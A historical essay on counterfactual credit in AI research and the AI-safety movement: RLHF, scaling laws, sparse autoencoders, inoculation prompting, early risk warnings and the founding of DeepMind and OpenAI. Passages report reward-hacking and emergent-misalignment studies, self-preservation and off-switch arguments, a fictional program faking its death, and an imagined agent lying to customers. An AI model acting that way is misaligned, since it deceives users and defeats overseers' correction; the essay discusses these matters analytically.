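Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for what it does, but for many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict their choices by scoring the clips. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, then

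P(person prefers clip 1) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

so people should prefer a clip that is one point ahead about 73% of the time. Meanwhile, the program learned to act in ways that earned high predicted scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what it did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it new behaviours such as a backflip.

The basic idea of training AI systems from human preferences did not depend on the OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who later made it famous. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the "same basic approach" as papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that they collected feedback much as Wilson and colleagues had in 2012. They describe their key contribution as scaling the approach up. Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom,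 and the method relied on hand-coded features. The 2017 robot tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the games used no hand-coded features. Wilson's experiments used simulated feedback rather than feedback from real people. The 2017 researchers had read these earlier papers, so they were building on that work rather than reaching the idea independently.

The five-year gap from 2012 to 2017 makes other researchers look slower than they were, because the 2017 experiments used learning algorithms from 2015 and 2016 that nobody had in 2012. Other teams were already scaling up related methods, such as learning a reward from demonstrations, and someone would probably have scaled up learning from preferences within a few years. It is hard to say who, partly because OpenAI and DeepMind, the two laboratories most likely to have competed for the result, wrote the paper together.

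Paul Christiano's contribution went beyond one paper. He had written about the approach since 2015, when, by his account, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on costly human judgements was impractical. Others also made important decisions. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people instead of simulated feedback, and in 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to apply the method to language models. Christiano later took over that team and left OpenAI in early 2021. Versions of the method have since become a standard part of training chatbots.

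Christiano thinks others would have adopted the method sooner or later, and that doing it early let researchers start on the harder problems that come next. His wild guess is that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the effect was larger. He attributes at least half of ChatGPT's impact to the method and thinks ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by something like 8 to 16 weeks, which implies at least 4 to 8 weeks for the method. The estimates differ by a factor of about ten, but both cover only acceleration, a possible harm, and leave out whatever the method did for safety.

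### Scaling laws

In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu reported that the errors of neural networks fall along a power law as training data grows. They found this in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported power laws for language models that covered model size and computing power as well as data. Doubling a model's size, for instance, reduced its prediction loss by about 5%.

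Kaplan's team knew the Baidu paper and cited it. Dario Amodei, a member of the team, had worked at Baidu until 2015 and wrote a speech-recognition paper there with some of Hestness's coauthors. A September 2019 paper by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, which predicts a network's error from both its size and the amount of training data, is a better candidate for an independent discovery. Kaplan's team noted that it appeared after they had completed their own work. That comparison suggests that the formula would have been found little or no later without OpenAI's researchers.

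OpenAI's researchers had far more influence on what happened next than Baidu's, who had published a similar result two years earlier. Four months after its scaling paper, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and other companies followed. The paper recommended putting most extra computing power into larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind researchers found that this left models with too little training data. If a different team had published first, the industry might have avoided that mistake, or made a different one. People also disagree about whether the episode was good for safety, since the same curves help people forecast dangerous abilities and persuade investors to fund the models that have them.

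### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who try to understand a language model from the inside soon find that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-expresses the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few "features", each ideally with one meaning. It learns by minimising

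(reconstruction error)² + α × (total feature activity)

where a larger α makes it use fewer features at once.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, and Bricken's team at Anthropic published a similar result on 4 October. Both teams started from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers that had suggested this family of methods. Bricken's team says that the others "independently investigated" the approach in response to that paper. But the two teams had other links. An interim report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, motivated Cunningham's team, and Anthropic chose a design similar to Sharkey's. Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the Anthropic paper, gave feedback on a draft of the Cunningham paper. The Long-Term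 Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the MATS programme, all major supporters of AI safety, had each helped a member of Cunningham's team.

Without Cunningham's team, the main result would still have arrived within weeks. Without Anthropic's interpretability researchers, it would have been delayed longer, because both teams would have lost their starting point. Somebody might still have found another route, since Yun and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI existential risk, had applied a similar technique to language models in 2021.

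The two papers also had different results. Cunningham and colleagues used 5 to 50 million samples of a model's activity and had mixed success with its MLP layers, which do much of its computation. Many of the features they found there never became active. Anthropic used 8 billion samples, at least 160 times as many, and periodically reset the inactive features, which made the method work on such a layer in a very small model. Cunningham's version needed little computing power, with one training run taking less than an hour on a single graphics processor, and the team released its code. Because the papers appeared only weeks apart, it is impossible to tell how much of the later interest was due to the first. Companies applied the method to full-sized models in 2024, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team made it a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results on practical tasks.

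### Inoculation prompting

Two papers called *Inoculation Prompting* appeared on the same day in October 2025, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025). If a company has to train a model on programs that cheat their tests, for example, adding an instruction to cheat to every training prompt makes the model less likely to cheat when nobody asks it to. Both groups suggest that this works because a model that already misbehaves on request needs to change less during training.

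According to *Inoculation prompting*, the forum post that announced both papers, the two groups learned of each other too late to merge their projects, so they coordinated the release and agreed on a name for the technique. Wichers and colleagues credit the name to Tan's group. One group may have had the idea months before the other, but both projects were well advanced when the groups learned of each other, so the technique would almost certainly have appeared even if only one group had worked on it.

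Again, the groups had a lot in common. Tan and a coauthor had helped write an earlier paper on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on a narrow bad behaviour become broadly malicious. It had already found that the problem disappeared if the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Tan and colleagues had funding from Open Philanthropy, among others, and thanked Samuel Marks of Anthropic, a coauthor of Wichers's paper, for comments. Several of Wichers's coauthors took part in MATS. One of them, Ariana Azarbal, also led a third project that applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Programmes like MATS put many people with similar training to work on the same few problems, which makes it more likely that several will reach the same result independently and makes each researcher easier to replace.

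The duplication was useful because the two groups studied different things. Tan and colleagues tested hidden triggers and traits such as speaking Spanish, while Wichers and colleagues concentrated on whether models kept their useful skills. Their results also conflicted. When only half the training examples were bad, Tan's group found that a general instruction to be malicious worked poorly, but Wichers's group had good results from adding an instruction to cheat to every example. A later post, *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, repeats seven of the two groups' set-ups to test whether adding almost any fixed instruction during training explains part of the effect. More than 40 later posts and comments link to the announcement, and *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) includes the technique in its study of defensive training methods. Since the papers came out together,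 neither group can take sole credit for this uptake.

### Logical induction

In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi. They treated the probabilities as prices in a betting market and required that no trader using an efficient strategy could make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, though theirs is far too slow to use.

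No independent version of the 2016 result by Garrabrant and his colleagues has come to light in more than ten years. This is weaker evidence that they were irreplaceable than it looks, because researchers gain little by rediscovering a published theorem. An independent version would have appeared only if another group had been close to the result in 2016, and very few people were working on the problem. If Garrabrant and his colleagues had done something else, the result might have come many years later or never.

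But it has mostly influenced a small circle of theorists, and it has had little visible effect on how companies train their models. In these five cases, the results that spread furthest were ones other people were close to finding. This may be because a problem with an obvious use attracts more people who might solve it.

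## Whether concern about AI risk would have arisen without its early advocates

The fear that machines might displace people is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals ever had, and that people would one day be "the inferior race". He thought the machines might treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need someone to repair them and build their successors. But he still urged readers to destroy every machine immediately.

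Alan Turing repeated the warning on BBC radio in 1951. In his talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and eventually take control. He referred to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler developed the idea.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener explained how a machine could do great damage by doing exactly what people had asked. He noted that draughts programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He imagined a factory that makes as many bottles as it can until the unsold stock bankrupts its owner, and a military computer that learns from war games with badly chosen rules and wins on points while its own country perishes. Machines act so fast that people may notice the mistake too late, so he thought we had "better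 be quite sure" that the purpose we give a machine is the one we want.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing, came to a similar view in 1959, the year Wiener first gave his paper as a lecture. Luke Muehlhauser quotes the relevant passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good expected an "explosion" in which machines design ever better machines, and thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he argued that an off switch might not help, because a machine cleverer than its operators could recommend who should guard the switch and later replace the guards with robots. He proposed an association to study the problem and hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980.

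Good's best-known paper, from 1965, opens by claiming that human survival depends on building a superintelligent machine early. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected the word "extinction" should replace "survival".

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had to start the debate about AI risk, because the idea was already easy to come across by 2000. Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, and the book was published in six other languages. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named human extinction as one possible result and thought competition would defeat any ban. Joy (2000), in *Why the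 future doesn't need us*, took a similar warning to the readers of *Wired*. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, dated his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that the technologies Joy feared were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight.

### From a warning to a field

Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas did not come from "a Few Great Men" but grew gradually as they passed from one person to the next. He is right about the ideas, but the writers he lists were less independent of one another than they appear in a list. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, Good worked with Turing, Vinge quoted Good, and Yudkowsky chose his life's work when he read a sentence by Vinge. Muehlhauser was also looking for forerunners of arguments he already found important. A commenter objected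 that such a list leaves out everyone who thought about the subject and was not worried.

The long gap between the warnings and any organised response is more informative. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed 67 computer scientists. About half of those who answered his question on an eventual machine takeover thought the risk was negligible, and most of the rest thought it was substantial. Neither the survey nor Good's appeal led to a research field. For four decades, it seems, no published paper cited Good's 1970 article for its discussion of superintelligent machines.

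The problem may have received little attention earlier because machines were too weak to make it urgent, or because nobody was willing to work on it full-time. The dates give some support to the second explanation. Yudkowsky started his institute in 2000 and Bostrom started his in 2005, although AI had made no dramatic advance that could have prompted them. But the internet had recently made it easier for enthusiasts to find one another. Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed ideas on the same mailing list, which dates from 1991, so they don't count as independent discoverers.

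People can expect machines to overtake them without wanting to prevent it. Moravec looked forward to it. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them taking people apart for spare atoms. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. He founded his institute to bring such machines about sooner, and later turned to making them safe. If Yudkowsky took several years to start worrying about what he predicted, other people who believed the same forecast might have taken as long, or never worried at all.

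Later writers added general arguments about goals. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, credits the main ones to Omohundro and Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged. Novelists had already described such behavior. In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program gathers resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. But Omohundro and Bostrom made a claim about nearly all such machines rather than describing one, and other people could then criticize that claim or try to test it. Burden et al. (2023) describe most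 thinking about the problem before 2000 as extremely speculative, and treat the modern form of the concern as a refinement of older fears.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, helped turn Wiener's warning into a mathematical research problem. He proposed that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from their behaviour. In 2016 he and three colleagues showed why this might solve Good's problem of the off switch. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it simply goes ahead, the expected value is

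0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it first lets the owner switch it off, and the owner knows whether the plan is good, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason would be weaker if the owner often judged plans wrongly, and a robot that was certain of its goal would gain nothing by waiting.

The remaining addition was a community with jobs and money. The 2016 entries in *Timeline of AI safety* include the launch of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the publication of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that presented the subject to machine-learning researchers as a set of practical experiments. Wiener and Good published in respectable places and had better scientific reputations than Yudkowsky, but they left no organisation behind.

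### Three books as causes

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and reached 17th on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August. Its effect on a few powerful readers is easier to trace than its effect on the public. Musk recommended it that August, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million for safety research. In February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

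Musk, however, had spoken publicly about the danger in June 2014, before *Superintelligence* appeared. Russell had raised it at a conference in 2013, and in spring 2014 he published a warning with Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. So attention was already growing before the book came out. Russell isn't an independent case, though, because the 2009 edition of his textbook cites Yudkowsky. *Superintelligence* probably made the argument respectable to people who were close to accepting it, which would have sped up their decisions by a year or two.

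Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) benefited from his standing. Bengio endorsed it on the cover as essential reading, and the BBC invited Russell to give its Reith Lectures in 2021. Even so, some neural network researchers dismissed him as a representative of an older kind of AI. Bengio continued his usual research for more than three years after praising the book.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, became a *New York Times* bestseller in autumn 2025. It appeared after Hinton and Bengio had spoken out and several governments had set up testing institutes, so it cannot have caused either development. It may have changed opinion since, but AI advanced so quickly in the following months that the book's effect is hard to separate from the effect of those advances.

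Polls suggest that the public needed little persuading from books to worry about AI. Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans were worried in 2015 that intelligent machines might threaten humanity's existence, and 55% in January 2023. Films about killer robots had reached far more people than Bostrom's writing.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In the mid-2010s all three played down the danger of AI. Hinton and Bengio later changed their minds, which raises the question of whether they were responding to arguments or to the AI systems themselves.

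Hinton had heard the arguments by 2015, when a *New Yorker* reporter listened to him talk with Bostrom at a meeting in London. Hinton expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. He said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and he feared that governments would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

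Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He gave two main reasons for his change of mind about them. Large language models had begun to do things he had thought were far off, such as explaining why a joke was funny. And while trying to design computers that worked more like brains, he had come to think that digital machines had a decisive advantage. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn from different data and then share what they learned by combining their internal settings, while people pass on knowledge slowly, in words. He had once thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, and now thought it might take 5 to 20.

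Bengio's change was similar. By about 2016 he accepted that the concern was valid and that a few people should study it, but he thought other problems were more pressing. He changed his priorities in the months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now he too thought 5 to 20 years likely. He has suggested that researchers find such risks hard to face because they want to feel good about their work.

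This could happen without any new argument about the danger. Suppose a scientist gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 20% chance of leading to disaster if it does. The chance of disaster within 20 years is then 1%. If a surprisingly capable model leads the scientist to raise the first figure to 60% but leave the second at 20%, the chance of disaster becomes 12%.

Capable models alone were not enough to cause concern. LeCun saw the same systems and knew the same arguments as Hinton and Bengio but remained unconvinced, partly because he thought language models were the wrong route to human-level intelligence. Hinton and Bengio seem to have needed both the models and the arguments, but they might have found adequate arguments on their own. Hinton's remark about less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones is close to what Butler wrote in 1863.

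Both people would probably have become alarmed within a year or two of seeing such models, regardless of who had written about the subject before. This is a guess about their private thoughts, and the evidence doesn't support an exact date. Without the early advocates, they would have had fewer organised efforts to join. In May 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had grown out of the existing field, organised the statement.

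### Surveys of AI researchers

Hinton and Bengio are only two people, but Katja Grace and her colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences, asking when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Year by which they gave this a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
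| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted society to give safety research more priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |

Support for safety research rose by 21 percentage points between the first two surveys. The second closed in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, and expected dates had barely moved by then. Between 2022 and 2023 the expected date moved 13 years earlier, but support hardly changed. Better models therefore seem to have changed researchers' views on timing without causing the rise in support for safety research. The early advocates and the field they built are a plausible cause of that rise, although everyday failures of deployed AI may also have contributed.

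Only about 15% to 21% of those invited to take the surveys replied, and the profession was larger and younger by the time of the later ones. The 2016 median risk estimate of 5% is hard to interpret because *Superintelligence* had already been out for two years and no comparable survey predates the advocates.

### A world without the warning

In 2025 David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, wrote an alternative history in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and neither Hinton nor Russell ever worries about AI. In this history, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Neural networks still improve, but Google, Microsoft and Chinese companies treat language models as dull office software. They see no reason to pay for training on human preferences, and customers deal with offensive answers themselves.

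In Manheim's scenario, a telephone company in 2025 rewards its AI agent for closing complaints quickly. The agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already called and found no fault. The company apologises and buys better monitoring software, but nobody draws a wider lesson. Firms then notice how capable larger models are. Because chips have kept improving, they catch up quickly and cheaply, and by 2028 AI runs much of the economy.

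| | What happened | Manheim's story |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the scale of GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Models on the scale of GPT-4 | 2023 | 2026 |
| Leading figures treat safety as urgent | 2023 | 2028 |

In reality, safety research had entered mainstream machine learning by 2016, seven years before GPT-4. In Manheim's story, safety becomes urgent two years after the equivalent model, so the world gains three years from slower AI progress but loses nine years of preparation relative to the technology. He admits that a story is not evidence. He wrote it to challenge people who blame Yudkowsky for hastening AI and assume there would have been more time to make it safe without him.

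One commenter thought the world of 2025 would look much more like the real one, even if nobody had directly replaced Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Different people and companies would lead, AI would be perhaps six to twelve months behind, and people would pay less attention to doom and do less alignment work (research on giving AI the goals its makers intend). Thinking machines were already a standard topic in philosophy classes and science fiction, and IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion. Yudkowsky had introduced some founders to funders, but many others were pursuing similar opportunities.

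Manheim replied that this treats technology as predetermined. He doubted Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field, and pointed out that solar power languished for about two decades when investors lost interest. He also thought engineers would have treated misbehaviour as a series of faults to patch and would have had no reason to ask what a more capable system might do.

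Much of the disagreement between Manheim and the commenter comes from how many people each imagines removing from history. Manheim removes the advocates, the laboratories and every scientist who might have replaced them, which makes a late response almost certain. The commenter removes the advocates but keeps the general interest in AI. Manheim also assumes that large models depended on founders who believed in human-level AI. This is doubtful for the basic technique, since Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, while working on translation, and Baidu published early scaling results. The assumption is more plausible for the willingness to spend huge sums on the technique. Both agree that there would have been less safety work.

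### How many years the advocates gained

The answer depends on what the early advocates accelerated. Before 1971, Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good had all published the idea that machines might displace people, so the advocates did not make that idea appear sooner.

The early advocates probably brought forward alarm among leading scientists and governments by zero to two years. Hinton and Bengio responded mainly to capable models, which the commenter guesses would have arrived six to twelve months later without those advocates. Governments might then have taken another year to react, with no existing field to advise them.

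The gain is larger for organised technical research, which had a foothold in mainstream machine learning by 2016. Without the advocates, it might have reached that point in about 2019 if Russell had still spoken out and engineers had begun studying badly specified goals because they kept finding them in their own systems. If it had taken models good enough to frighten Hinton, the date would have been about 2024. On these estimates, the advocates brought the research forward by three to eight years. AI itself might have developed six to twelve months more slowly without them, so the extra preparation comes to roughly two to seven years. Under Manheim's assumptions, it would be nine.

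These figures are judgements, and they apply to the early advocates as a group. If only Bostrom or only Yudkowsky had been missing, the other would still have been writing, so the delay would probably have been shorter.

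## Founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The guess that AI would be six to twelve months behind where it is now without the early AI safety advocates depends largely on how three companies began. DeepMind got its first big investment through people in the AI safety movement. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly so that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would not build AGI alone. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In the simplest version of this history, Yudkowsky set off the whole AI race by making an introduction at a party. To judge that version, we have to ask who else could have made each step happen.

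### DeepMind

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis met at University College London around 2009. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and traces his interest in the subject to a book by Kurzweil. In 2011 he told readers of LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, had already founded a video game company. Both wanted to build general-purpose AI before they met anyone who would fund it, so they did not need Yudkowsky to give them the goal.

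In August 2010 both men spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran with the support of the investor Peter Thiel. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), credits Yudkowsky with introducing the two to Thiel. Hassabis has said he planned long in advance what he would say if he got a minute with Thiel, and decided to talk about chess, which Thiel also plays. They soon pitched their company to him, and Thiel and his firm, Founders Fund, invested about £1.4 million.

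Hassabis had come to San Francisco hoping to reach Thiel, so he would probably have managed it without Yudkowsky's help that evening. The conference was harder to replace, because few investors in 2010 wanted to hear about human-level AI. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), reports that Thiel liked the company in 2010 partly because backing it went against conventional opinion. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds it bizarre that anyone thought so in 2012, but if Thiel was even roughly right, founders who failed to raise money in 2010 could have raised it about two years later.

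Those two years could have mattered a good deal. Google started its own neural network team in 2011, and in autumn 2012 Hinton's group won an image-recognition contest by such a margin that large companies began bidding for researchers like them. If DeepMind had started after that, it would have competed with Google and Facebook for staff from the start, and Legg and Hassabis might have taken jobs there instead. Tallinn and Musk also invested early, but they moved in the same circles as Thiel and Yudkowsky, so they are not fully independent substitutes.

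According to Mallaby, Musk also boasted of his investment to Larry Page, one of Google's founders, which may have prompted Google to buy DeepMind. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who he thought could not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk bid too, but Hassabis chose Google in 2014, mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Google also accepted two safety terms, agreeing to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board.

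Most founders would have taken the highest bid without asking for such terms, so Hassabis and his partners look hard to replace at this point. But the terms achieved little. In 2015 the board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. Suleyman kept pressing Google for stronger oversight, but the reviewer thinks he lacked the political skill to get it. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons.

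### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

Much of the fame of Yudkowsky's introduction comes from a post Sam Altman wrote on 3 February 2023, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

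Altman had reasons to say this whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky had been warning that companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed, and he would lose some of his authority to condemn the race if he had helped to start it. The newsletter Smoking Robot read the post as a retort. But Altman also thought earlier AI was likely to be safer, and he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. He may have meant the post as a sincere compliment, even though Yudkowsky was bound to hate it.

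Altman had no first-hand knowledge of DeepMind's fundraising, but he took part in the decision to start OpenAI. His claim about that decision is also more believable because he gave up a little credit by making it. Yet when he proposed the project to Musk in 2015, he cited the danger of leaving AGI to Google. He could also have learned to worry about AI from someone else. According to a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, he and Musk both read *Superintelligence*, and each met Bostrom in 2015.

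Altman's post is decent evidence that Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI's founders, but poor evidence of how much. Altman would have had to compare Yudkowsky with people like Hinton, or with the engineers who designed the chips, to know that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else, and he made no such comparison.

### OpenAI's founders in court

In 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own profit. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The trial created an unusually good record of how an AI company began, because the founders testified under oath, opposing lawyers questioned them, and both sides produced emails from the time. But the people who made this record had billions of dollars at stake.

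Musk testified that he would have set up a nonprofit to develop safe AI even if he had never teamed up with Altman and Brockman, according to WYSU's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). He said he came up with the idea for OpenAI and its name, recruited the key people and provided all the initial funding. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that without Musk "there would be no OpenAI, pure and simple".

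| Claim | How it helped the side that made it |
|---|---|
| Musk would have started such a nonprofit without Altman and Brockman | It made their fortunes look unearned. Brockman's stake alone was worth about $30 billion. |
| Without Musk there would be no OpenAI | It made his gifts the foundation of the charity, and so made any breach of its purpose look worse. |
| Musk left because he could not have control, and OpenAI succeeded without him | It made the lawsuit look like a competitor's grudge and reduced his share of the credit. |

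Musk's claim and Molo's are consistent, and together they imply that Musk was indispensable and would have been enough on his own, while his partners were replaceable. But "a nonprofit to develop safe AI" is a much broader description than "OpenAI". Musk and Altman might each have founded an organisation without the other, and neither organisation need have resembled the company that released ChatGPT.

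Musk also traced OpenAI to a quarrel with Page, who called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about machines that might one day be conscious. He has often said that OpenAI would not exist without that remark, a claim that appears in Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, but *The New York Times* places it at one in July 2015. If the later date is right, Altman had already proposed the project before the quarrel. Whatever the date, Musk had other motives. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he told the court he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had all the money, computers and talent.

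*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the proposal Altman emailed to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". In June Altman suggested starting with seven to ten people, and Musk agreed. The emails strongly suggest that the idea was not Musk's alone, but they do not prove that it was Altman's, because the two may have discussed it earlier.

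### Sutskever, the money and the verdict

Musk probably contributed most to OpenAI as a recruiter. Ilya Sutskever, whom he described as perhaps one of the top three AI researchers in the world, turned down $6 million a year from Google to join, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk testified that Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin repeatedly tried to keep Sutskever, and that Page never spoke to Musk again. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned that DeepMind was about to make everyone huge counteroffers, and Musk offered to phone anyone who was wavering.

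According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, Brockman said that he and Altman also courted Sutskever and nine other people at a meeting in the Napa Valley. The updates also report a November 2015 text message in which Sutskever worried that the work would become very stressful and that, with Musk paying, it would be "hard to stop". Brockman testified that Musk's name attracted some candidates and put others off.

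Brockman testified, against his own side's interest, that he could not have telephoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as Musk did when OpenAI needed computing power, though he said Altman was also looking for help. Musk, who had claimed in 2023 to have given OpenAI $100 million, conceded under questioning that the figure was $38 million. He gave it between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026).

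According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024), other donors gave more than $90 million, so Musk supplied at most a third of the nonprofit's money. His promise may have mattered more than his payments. Altman and Brockman had planned to announce $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and said he would cover whatever others did not provide. In a February 2016 email that Tech Emails lists among the exhibits, Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years. Musk gave less than two-thirds of that total, but by then the researchers had joined.

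Another rich backer could perhaps have replaced Musk. In June 2015 Altman proposed Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz for the governing board, though the emails do not show that any of them had agreed to anything. Without Musk, Altman would probably have started a smaller laboratory inside Y Combinator, and it might well have lost Sutskever to Google. Without Altman and Brockman, Musk would probably have started an AI laboratory of some kind, since he had tried to buy DeepMind the year before, but it would have been less likely to be a nonprofit. In November 2015 he wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, and he founded xAI as a for-profit company in 2023.

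The founders' later quarrel over control shows more clearly what difference individuals made. OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the job of CEO in autumn 2017, and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused. Musk acknowledged seeking control but said he expected his share to fall below half within a few years. If the other three had agreed, OpenAI might have become part of Tesla, where, according to Brockman, Musk intended to develop AGI in secret. When Musk announced his departure in February 2018, Josh Achiam, a safety researcher, objected that racing to build AGI was reckless. Musk called him a jackass, and Dario Amodei later gave Achiam a jackass-shaped trophy.

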